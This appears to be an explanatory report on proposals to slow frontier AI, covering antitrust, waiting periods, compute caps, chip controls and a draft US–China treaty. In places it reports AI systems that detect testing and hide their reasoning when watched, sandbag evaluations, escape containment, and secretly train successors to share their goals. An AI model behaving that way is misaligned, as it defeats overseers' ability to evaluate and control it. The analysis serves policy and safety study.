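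Lawyers disagree about how a court would judge a real slowdown. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have described their plans badly, because antitrust economists consider whether an agreement reduces output before they consider its purpose. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he suggests the companies could have emphasized developing safety protocols together and presented slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition.

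Lawrence's argument is strongest for a short pause to fix a known danger, when the alternative might be an accident that damages the whole industry. It is harder to apply to an open-ended agreement to build less capable models. Companies can also use safety cooperation to hide an agreement to do too little. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do more than the law required.

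Four subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They say the agreement would make their subscriptions less valuable and that the coordination began with the July statement. The statement is weak evidence of an agreement, since individual employees signed it and complained that nobody had the tools to coordinate.

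Legislation would remove much of this difficulty, because if Congress ordered every frontier company to wait, none would have to make an agreement with a competitor.

### Whether the leaders would profit

The commercial objection is that a slowdown would protect the companies already ahead. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, says "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls the request a pretext for building a cartel.

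The companies have commercial interests at stake. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead over China, and Chinese state media dismissed his plan as a response to Chinese competition. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on November 19.

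Common safety standards could also give leading companies power over their rivals. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Its example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security consortium, whose members had exclusive access to an early version of Mythos.

In the companies' defense, the pauses slowed their own work while competitors were free to continue. Anthropic also announced its pretraining delay less than two weeks after its listing, when it had strong reason to reassure investors about growth. A company seeking only to protect itself would probably not have asked for two parts of Amodei's proposed law. States could adopt stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had complied with the safety rules.

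The design of the rules is a better guide to who would benefit than the motives of the people proposing them. A limit on capability would reduce the leaders' advantage, because it would stop them first and let smaller developers continue until they reached it. The leaders might still benefit if they all spent less on training and charged the same prices. Large companies could also more easily afford expensive monitoring and evaluation. Lawmakers could reduce these advantages by having a public body set the thresholds and applying the most expensive requirements only to the most capable models.

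Commercial pressure could also make a slowdown too weak. Anthropic is adopting a 14-day waiting period, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. Representative Greg Casar, who is sponsoring a ban on superintelligence with Senator Bernie Sanders, considers even Amodei's full proposal insufficient, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) replies that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes powerful AI can be safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

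## Waiting periods and compute caps: how much delay throttling buys

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. His November essay proposes requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Other researchers would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or build limits into the chips. All three approaches mainly delay the next model, and most would do little about agents that are already running.

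### Amodei's waiting period

The waiting period is meant to prevent runaway recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which in turn build better ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At the mild end, AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the extreme end, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that any company that allowed it would be acting dangerously.

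A developer could still use a new model for other purposes during the waiting period. The rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on itself and may extend it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The mathematician Olle Häggström is unimpressed. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and said Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 when the driver needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises Amodei's preferred speed from 50 to 85.

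Anthropic's rule exempts alignment, security and safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and that outsiders cannot see whether it keeps the rule. METR's embedded evaluators could perhaps check, but Anthropic grants their access voluntarily and could withdraw it if a finding were inconvenient.

### How much time the waiting period would gain

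Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and has tried to estimate these delays. Its simulation, the AI Futures Model, starts from a forecaster's assumptions and projects when AI will reach certain milestones. The delay from a policy is the difference between the projected dates with and without it.

One milestone is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. A later one is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland reports these median delays:

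| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

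The delays are shorter than the waiting periods added together. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, and six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. But research continues during each wait, because the company still has its previous model. If a new model makes research *r* times as fast as the previous one did, a wait of *L* days costs:

*L* × (1 − 1/*r*) days

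With *r* at 1.4, each 14-day wait delays progress by 4 days, and six of them delay it by 24. Six waits of 60 to 90 days delay it by 103 to 154 days (roughly 3.4 to 5 months). These results are close to the AI Futures Project's medians only because 1.4 is a convenient choice. Six 14-day waits would delay progress by about 8 days if each model made research 1.1 times as fast, and by 42 days if each doubled the speed. A waiting period therefore gains the most time when AI is speeding up research the most.

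The formula also helps explain why Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining gains so little. Anthropic delayed a single run once, and its engineers can keep improving existing models through further training in the meantime. The delayed run can then use anything they learn. If having the new model six weeks earlier would have made research only 6 percent faster, the delay sets research back by 42 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about 2.4 days. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates this setback. The security repairs that Anthropic made during those weeks may matter more than the lost time.

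All figures in the table are medians of wide distributions. For the 60–90-day period, Lifland also generously assumed that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only significant advances, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

Researchers are unsure how much AI is speeding up research even now. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's November estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the increase, but Anthropic had redacted some of the evidence from the published report.

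### A nine-month lag

Lifland would prefer a longer wait. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested making companies wait at least nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. If a new generation arrived every three months, researchers would be using models three generations behind the newest. If each generation made research 1.4 times as fast as the one before, they would initially work at 1/1.4³, or about 36 percent, of the speed that the newest model allowed.

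A long lag has some advantages besides the delay. The public would probably get each model before the company used it for research, so outsiders could find its faults first. An AI capable of sabotaging research, or of secretly training its successor to share its goals, would have to wait before it could do either. And people who doubt that AI will dramatically speed up research would lose little by accepting the rule, because if they were right it would hardly slow anyone down.

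Auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI research. Exempting safety work and testing would make this harder, because companies could present other research as safety work. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that training has no obvious end. A company that kept fine-tuning a model would want the nine months to run from the original training, even if the latest round had made the model much more capable.

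The same reader worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment. Releasing a model to the public during the lag would provide some feedback, but customers would not ask it to design its successor, so developers would still know little about how it behaved in the job that worried them most.

### Capping the compute used for research

A waiting period limits which models may do research, but a company could still run as many copies of its older models as it liked. A cap on research compute would limit the number of copies too. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* counts three uses as a company's research compute: experiments to find better software, AI agents working as researchers, and the final training runs of frontier models. It measures the total in H100 equivalents, where an H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

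Its median estimate is that a company with a tenth of the research compute would take about six times as long to go through an AI takeoff, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. The 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is less than tenfold presumably because a company that had to cut back would drop its least useful experiments first.

If this estimate is right, a severe cap would gain far more time than a waiting period. The AI Futures Project uses 18 months as an example of how long it might take to get from fully automated coding to an AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Multiplying that by six gives nine years, with a range of about 5 to 12 years. This is only a rough figure because it combines results from two separate exercises. Such a cap would also take away nine-tenths of companies' research compute, which is one reason they might resist it more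 strongly than a 60-day wait.

### How auditors would measure a cap

Research is hard to define, so the AI Futures Project would set the cap indirectly. A company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it published, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The group would apply these shares once AI had fully automated software engineering. As another commenter observed, no American statute mentions such limits, so the government would probably need a new law to impose them.

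Under the publication requirement, auditors would not have to separate safety research from capabilities research, which can be almost impossible because many experiments contribute to both. A company could still use its safety allocation to improve its models, but it would pay for the whole experiment and have to share the results with its competitors. The group would start by reserving about 5 percent of compute for safety, small enough to be tolerable even if companies misused all of it, and raise the share once the system was working. Its forecasts still assume that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

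Auditors inside each company would check that the chips reserved for customers were serving them. The company would also have to promise not to buy AI-generated training data or train on its customers' data. Otherwise, it could sell computing power to a friendly firm and buy back the results, and the work would count as serving customers. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify the shares if the penalties were sufficiently harsh.

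The government would measure the capabilities of the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and tighten the shares if progress was too fast. It could use the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Companies might train their models to do badly on these tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks and having other AI systems review the company's research.

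A percentage cap would also become less restrictive as a company bought more chips. If its total compute doubled every year, a company that had cut its research compute to a tenth would be back to the original amount after about 3.3 years. A cap on the number of chips would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to lower it as algorithms improved.

### Whether less compute means slower research

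*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* offers only an estimate, and other work on the question is mixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studies the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In its simple model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of this time horizon, so a horizon that doubled every six months would instead take a year to double.

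This follows from assuming that algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out an explosion driven by software alone. But many supporters of a cap worry about that scenario. If thousands of AI researchers could find better algorithms with very few experiments, a cap would slow them much less than the paper predicts.

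In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how many operations it took to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Even so, he doubts that compute caps alone would slow this kind of innovation much.

His evidence is strongest against a cap on the size of any single experiment, because many useful experiments would fit under it. A cap on a company's total research compute would be tighter, since all its experiments, AI researchers and training runs would have to share it. Automated researchers would need chips to think, unlike the human researchers who found these 36 improvements.

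The time gained could also disappear when the cap ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting training compute leads to rapid progress later only if someone removes or evades the policy suddenly and developers can catch up with where they would have been. A company selling access to its models could keep buying chips during a cap, so it might be ready to catch up quickly. Lifting the cap gradually would reduce this danger, but a government might find that difficult if a rival was already catching up.

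### Capping compute or blocking unsafe models

Amodei would rather have the authorities block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. Lifland agrees that governments should have this power, but his group prefers compute caps as the main way to slow development.

In August, the AI Futures Project had considered something close to Amodei's approach the best in principle. It suggested that independent assessors examine each company's safety case (its argument that its work is safe) and estimate the risk. The government could then forbid a company to exceed, for example, a 1 percent chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 17 months, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40 percent. The group chose roughly that risk for its example, which assumed that full-speed development carried a 75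 percent risk and that the United States wanted to stay ahead of China. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Assessing risk directly has two advantages over a cap. Capping compute at a fixed percentage gains most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, but that time would be more valuable later, when the danger was greater and AI could help more with safety research. A cap also gives a company little reason to respond to specific warnings. If staff caught a model trying to train its successor to share its own goals, the company should withdraw the model, and a requirement to keep assessed risk low would give it a reason to do so.

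By December, the AI Futures Project had turned against relying on this method for now, as shown by the title of a post Lifland cites, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Its August proposal had already listed several weaknesses. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit, by contrast, would apply to every frontier company equally.

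Recent experience gives some reason to doubt the assessments. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under Amodei's law, officials could have blocked the release, but they would have had to decide what to do with an inconclusive result. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of companies' risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game.

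For now, a cap looks easier to enforce, because auditors can count chips more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. It is still a crude measure, and officials would need the power to block a clearly dangerous model even if its developer had stayed under the cap.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes waiting until a cap is needed. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the government define in advance when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. This would disrupt little if the danger never appeared, but officials would have to recognize in time that companies had crossed the threshold. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing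 down would do more good than harm. One risk is losing ground to China, though ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it.

### Limits built into chips

Caps and waiting periods both depend on inspecting companies. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want the hardware to enforce some of the limits itself. They call their plan a Compute Pause Button, although it is a collection of controls and no single switch operates them all. Its technical part has four mechanisms:

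| Mechanism | How it could work | Effect on an agent already running |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP cap | The hardware stops after a set number of operations | Stops it when the allowance runs out, if the cap covers inference |
| Offline licensing | A chip needs a valid license, which its owner can load without a network connection | Stops it when the license expires |
| Model locking | A model runs only on approved hardware | Could stop a stolen copy from running elsewhere |
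| Fixed sets | Chips can exchange data quickly only within an approved group | Little, because an agent needs few chips |

Al Ramiah and colleagues would combine these with controls on who can make, buy and export chips. They concede that some mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require changes to the hardware. Export controls already exist, but nobody operates a worldwide register of AI chips. Chips that companies already own would lack the new hardware and could remain outside the system for years unless governments collected or monitored them.

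Arithmetic shows why a chip cannot simply count operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two limits that regulatory proposals often use: 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. A cluster running at the first limit would reach the second in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would be far below the cluster limit but would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than ten months.

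Ordinary use of AI takes a lot of computation too. About 800 of these chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in a year of answering customers' questions. A cap that only counted operations would therefore stop a busy AI service as well as a forbidden training run. To stop only the training run, the hardware would have to detect what kind of work it was doing, or restrict the fast connections that large training runs normally use. Distributed training could get around limits on connections, at extra cost.

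Even if regulators counted compute correctly, they would not know how capable a model was. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that training a model to reason often improves it much more per operation than other training done after pretraining. Giving a finished model better tools, such as web search, can also make it more capable. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the limits regularly and lower them whenever a model achieves the same test results with less compute than before, but regulators would still be reacting to a model that already existed.

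### Agents that are already running

None of the waiting periods would have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, because they would have left OpenAI free to test its agents' hacking skills. A longer wait might even give a company more time to run such tests.

A cap on research compute would leave room for a large swarm of agents. Under a 5 percent limit, a company with 100,000 chips could still use 5,000 of them for research. Running 1,200 agents at 50 tokens a second each would take the equivalent of about 15 chips. If that estimate were a hundred times too low, they would need 1,500, which is still within the limit. The AI Futures Project's plan could also increase the number of agents outside the company, since it would require that 70 percent of compute go to serving customers.

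Licenses could stop an agent on any chip that required one, but if they were renewed monthly, the agent could keep running for up to a month after someone discovered it. Officials could stop it sooner if they could cancel a license remotely, but an offline chip would never receive the cancellation. An agent that had broken into a licensed data center would also be running under the data center's valid license. The Compute Pause Button paper mentions hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically, but an agent on fourteen chips would be too small to trigger it.

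Model locking is more promising against an AI that copies itself to stolen machines, because the copy would be useless there if the lock held. Locking would not help with open weights that people had already downloaded without a lock. The lock would also have to withstand AI systems that are good at finding security flaws. In 2026, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the environments meant to contain them.

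Controls strong enough to stop AI agents that are already running could do much more damage by mistake than a waiting period could. A company that waited 60 days unnecessarily would lose some research time and could then use its model normally. If a licensing authority made an error or an attacker stole its keys, hospitals and banks around the world might lose their AI systems when the licenses expired. Governments would need a quick renewal process that an escaped AI could not use.

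## MIRI's draft treaty to halt superintelligence and the politics of a US–China deal

A cap on AI research in either the US or China would not stop anyone in the other country. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted a treaty that would bind both countries first and eventually all others. They want a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. MIRI turned to treaties after losing hope that anyone could align even a limited AI in time.

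The draft has fifteen articles, with commentary comparing them to earlier arms control agreements. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The parties would also give up work that materially advances toward superintelligence, because nobody knows how far developers could go before they built it by accident. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version under the same title in July. In both versions they concede that the political will does not exist, but they think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately.

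### Limits on training

The treaty would regulate training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned without an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned without an exemption |

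The ban would cover training runs smaller than some that companies had already completed. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much compute as the limit, and Llama 3.1-405B used 38 times as much. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the compute limit low because setting it too high could be disastrous. One of their precedents is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of their largest warships.

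The separate limit on further training applies to models that already exist, including 50 to 100 that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have open weights, which governments cannot recall, but Scher and colleagues think governments could stop people from heavily modifying these models.

Anyone planning a training run in the middle range would have to submit all the code and data for it. American and Chinese inspectors would be at the site, and either side could refuse permission. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt safe activities, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology.

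### Registering the chips

Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares this to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would exempt nearly all private individuals.

Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and gather them into monitored sites. Large data centers could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. Moving registered chips would require two weeks' notice, and nobody could destroy broken chips without supervision, since an owner might otherwise report chips as scrapped and keep using them. Inspectors would also monitor chip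 factories.

The choice of 16 chips makes sense because a single undeclared cluster of that size could do little forbidden training in a reasonable time. At their full rated speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. If each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² and almost five years to reach 10²⁴.

An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, review training runs and propose new limits. Any party could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice examination of a suspicious site.

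The council would have to approve these inspections by consensus, which, read literally, would let Washington or Beijing block an inspection of its own facilities. Both countries would therefore also monitor each other with satellites and other intelligence methods, and neither would be allowed to interfere with the other's monitoring. This would make the agreement less dependent on the council, but it is a poor substitute for examining the chips on site.

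### Agents already running

The draft would allow most inference, because its purpose is to prevent new and more dangerous models while letting people keep using existing ones. In registered facilities, monitors would first try to determine whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Agents already running when the treaty took effect could generally keep running.

An agent might run on unregistered chips. Fourteen H100s can hold the weights of Mistral Large 4 in memory, so an operator could add two more for working memory and stay within the 16-chip limit.

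The treaty would be more useful against an escaped agent in a large data center. Officials would know where the chips were and who owned them, and might already have inspectors there. Scher and colleagues note that gathering chips into known facilities would make them easier to disable if a country broke the agreement. That would also help officials shut down a rogue AI. Someone would still have to notice the AI, though, and a swarm as large as the one that attacked Hugging Face could use only a tiny share of a data center's chips.

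Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their rules would be inadequate once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could substantially automate AI development. Like Barnett in a later paper, they want governments to act before anyone trains such a model, so that governments do not also have to control inference.

It may already be too late for that, since AI is helping to build its successors, as Amodei has warned. Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also says this kind of self-improvement has begun, according to the Turkish news report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* (DonanımHaber). A treaty signed now would probably need stronger limits on inference than the draft contains.

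### How a fixed cap loses its effect

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* every year, then after *t* years a fixed cap permits as much progress as a cap *gᵗ* times larger would today. The table shows three possible rates over three years:

| Yearly improvement | Total after three years | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run | H100s that would match 16 today |
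|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.6 |
| 6 times | 216 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.07 |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.004 |

Scher and colleagues use the lowest rate, which comes from historical trends. The other two are within the range of 3 to 60 that Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, cites elsewhere. At the lowest rate, a legal run three years from now would be equivalent to about 70 percent of the compute that trained Llama 3.1-405B. At the middle rate, it would be equivalent to more than twice the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP frontier run, and at the highest rate, about 40 times the compute of that frontier run.

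The limit on clusters would fail in the same way. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At the lowest rate, after three years, two to six home computers would be as useful for training as 16 H100s are now. At the middle rate, one would be more than enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

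Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Regulators would have little warning of another improvement like that.

These figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate during the halt. That could be too pessimistic, because a ban on large training runs would prevent some of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But many useful experiments are small enough to be legal, so a cap alone would not stop algorithms from improving.

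The draft therefore allows the limits to change. The head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could refuse if it was benefiting from the looser limit.

### Restricting research

Changing the limits often enough might not work, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on distributed training, better AI chips, and methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The technical body would monitor some of this research and ban the rest. Scientists could still develop AI for narrower purposes, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation.

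The draft's commentary compares this to American controls on nuclear research. Under the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it. To detect forbidden AI research, inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They would also check the medium-sized training runs they approved for unfamiliar techniques, which could be evidence of such research. Scher and colleagues consider this monitoring manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills to do the research.

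MIRI admits that banning research is normally a bad idea, and the research ban is probably the hardest part of its draft treaty to enforce. A researcher can keep a new algorithm in a notebook, which is much easier to hide than 100,000 chips. Counting skilled researchers also becomes less useful as AI agents take over their work. If a registered data center were running thousands of agents, inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary programming. Auditors enforcing a waiting period at one company would face the same problem.

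### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. A bilateral agreement would so gain more time than a pause by the United States alone, but not the decades that MIRI thinks researchers may need.

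Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to persuade or pressure nearly every other country into joining. Members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure, while non-members could not buy AI chips and might face sanctions. This threat is credible because Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

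Chip controls would have less effect on a country that already had enough chips or could obtain them illegally. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that despite American export controls, China would be getting nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centers abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips at the end of 2027. The United States has since tightened its rules on both. A treaty would have an advantage over these controls because the Chinese government would be helping to find the chips.

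Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's position on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities. Monitoring chip factories would be more sensitive than nuclear inspections because the factories are central to Taiwan's economy.

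The NPT also shows how much more an AI treaty would have to achieve. It has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea, a former member, built them too. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think one country building one superintelligence would be comparable to a large-scale nuclear war, so even an AI treaty with nearly universal membership could fail completely.

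### Secret projects

A member country could also cheat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate any data center with more than about 10,000 H100s from its size, power use and supply records. Finding smaller sites would depend on the country's own police and regulators, who might be helping to hide them.

Someone could cheat by spreading training across many small clusters. If each of the 101 small clusters that matched GPT-4 in the simulation had 16 H100s, together they would cost around $50 million, a small sum for a government. They would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 18 days if working at separate sites didn't slow them down. The draft forbids linking small clusters to avoid the rules, but inspectors could enforce this only if they found the clusters.

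The opening months would be especially dangerous because nobody would yet have a complete list of the chips, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some. Scher and colleagues therefore reject plans that would monitor only new chips or rely on owners to volunteer their old ones. Safety depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

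### Sanctions, sabotage and force

If one country accused another of breaking the agreement, the accused would have five days to respond. The council could then require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Members could also freeze assets, ban visas, or appeal to the UN Security Council. In an extreme case, they could carry out a targeted cyberattack or military strike on the offending project.

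Five days could be a long time, because a data center with 100,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. It would reach 1.7 × 10²⁵ in five days and 10²⁶, the size of a frontier run, in 29 days. Countries could act sooner in an emergency, but they would have less time to check whether the alarm was genuine.

Scher and colleagues accept this risk to keep existing AI available. They acknowledge that if the world dismantled its chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. That would give other countries far longer to intervene, but people would lose most of the benefits of AI in the meantime.

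As a last step, the treaty relies on the same sabotage and missile strikes as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal for deterrence, but it would place more conditions on their use. Except in an emergency, attackers would have to exhaust the alternatives first. They would also have to limit the damage, explain their reasons publicly and stop once the forbidden work had ended. The council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

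These conditions would be most useful against smaller countries, where the United States and China could act together. If either of the two broke the treaty, it could block the council from acting, and the other would have to decide alone whether to attack a nuclear power. The treaty would give that decision a clearer legal basis, and inspections might provide better evidence, but the danger of war would be much the same as without a treaty. MIRI responds that states frightened of superintelligence might attack each other even without a treaty, and that an agreement gives them alternatives to try first.

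A country could also leave the treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it could not build superintelligence. A government determined to build it would have little reason to cooperate, so announcing a withdrawal could itself start a crisis.

### Safety research during a halt

In her influential *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that a pause would limit researchers to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, that capabilities might jump when the pause ended, and that development would move underground or to countries with weaker rules.

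Her first objection has lost some force because existing models are now much stronger, and MIRI's draft would let researchers keep studying them.

The limit on further training would still hinder research. A model originally trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could be trained with only 10²³ more, or 0.1 percent of the original compute. That would be enough for many small experiments, but perhaps not for a study of how bad behavior develops during long reinforcement learning. The technical body could exempt such a study, but either the United States or China could veto the exemption.

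Some researchers would prefer a short pause, after which AI would do alignment research much faster than people can. Scher and colleagues think this might work but would be an irresponsible gamble. Early AI systems might not be able to solve the hardest problems, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. The systems would also have to be aligned already, or people would have to get honest work out of misaligned ones. MIRI would therefore rely largely on human researchers, which helps explain why it wants to prepare for a halt lasting decades.

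### The end of the halt

A long halt makes Belrose's second objection more serious. If companies could already do 10²⁶ FLOP runs when the treaty began, lifting the 10²⁴ limit would allow an immediate hundredfold increase. The increase would be larger if factories had kept making chips for permitted uses, and larger still if researchers had secretly improved their algorithms.

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had years of successes and experts agreed that their methods worked. They also suggest moving all frontier development into a single project under global monitoring. Raising the compute limit tenfold at a time and studying each new generation of models would be safer than removing the limit at once. But if the treaty collapsed in a dispute, nobody could insist on gradual steps.

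They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. If it ended with a rush, some of that benefit would be lost, but the five years of research would remain. Whether the halt was worthwhile would then depend on how much researchers learned.

### The power of the enforcers

The agreement would give governments considerable power to monitor data centers, track AI researchers and restrict what they publish. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse this power. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. They propose to reduce the danger by defining the enforcers' authority narrowly, requiring transparency and giving several countries a say.

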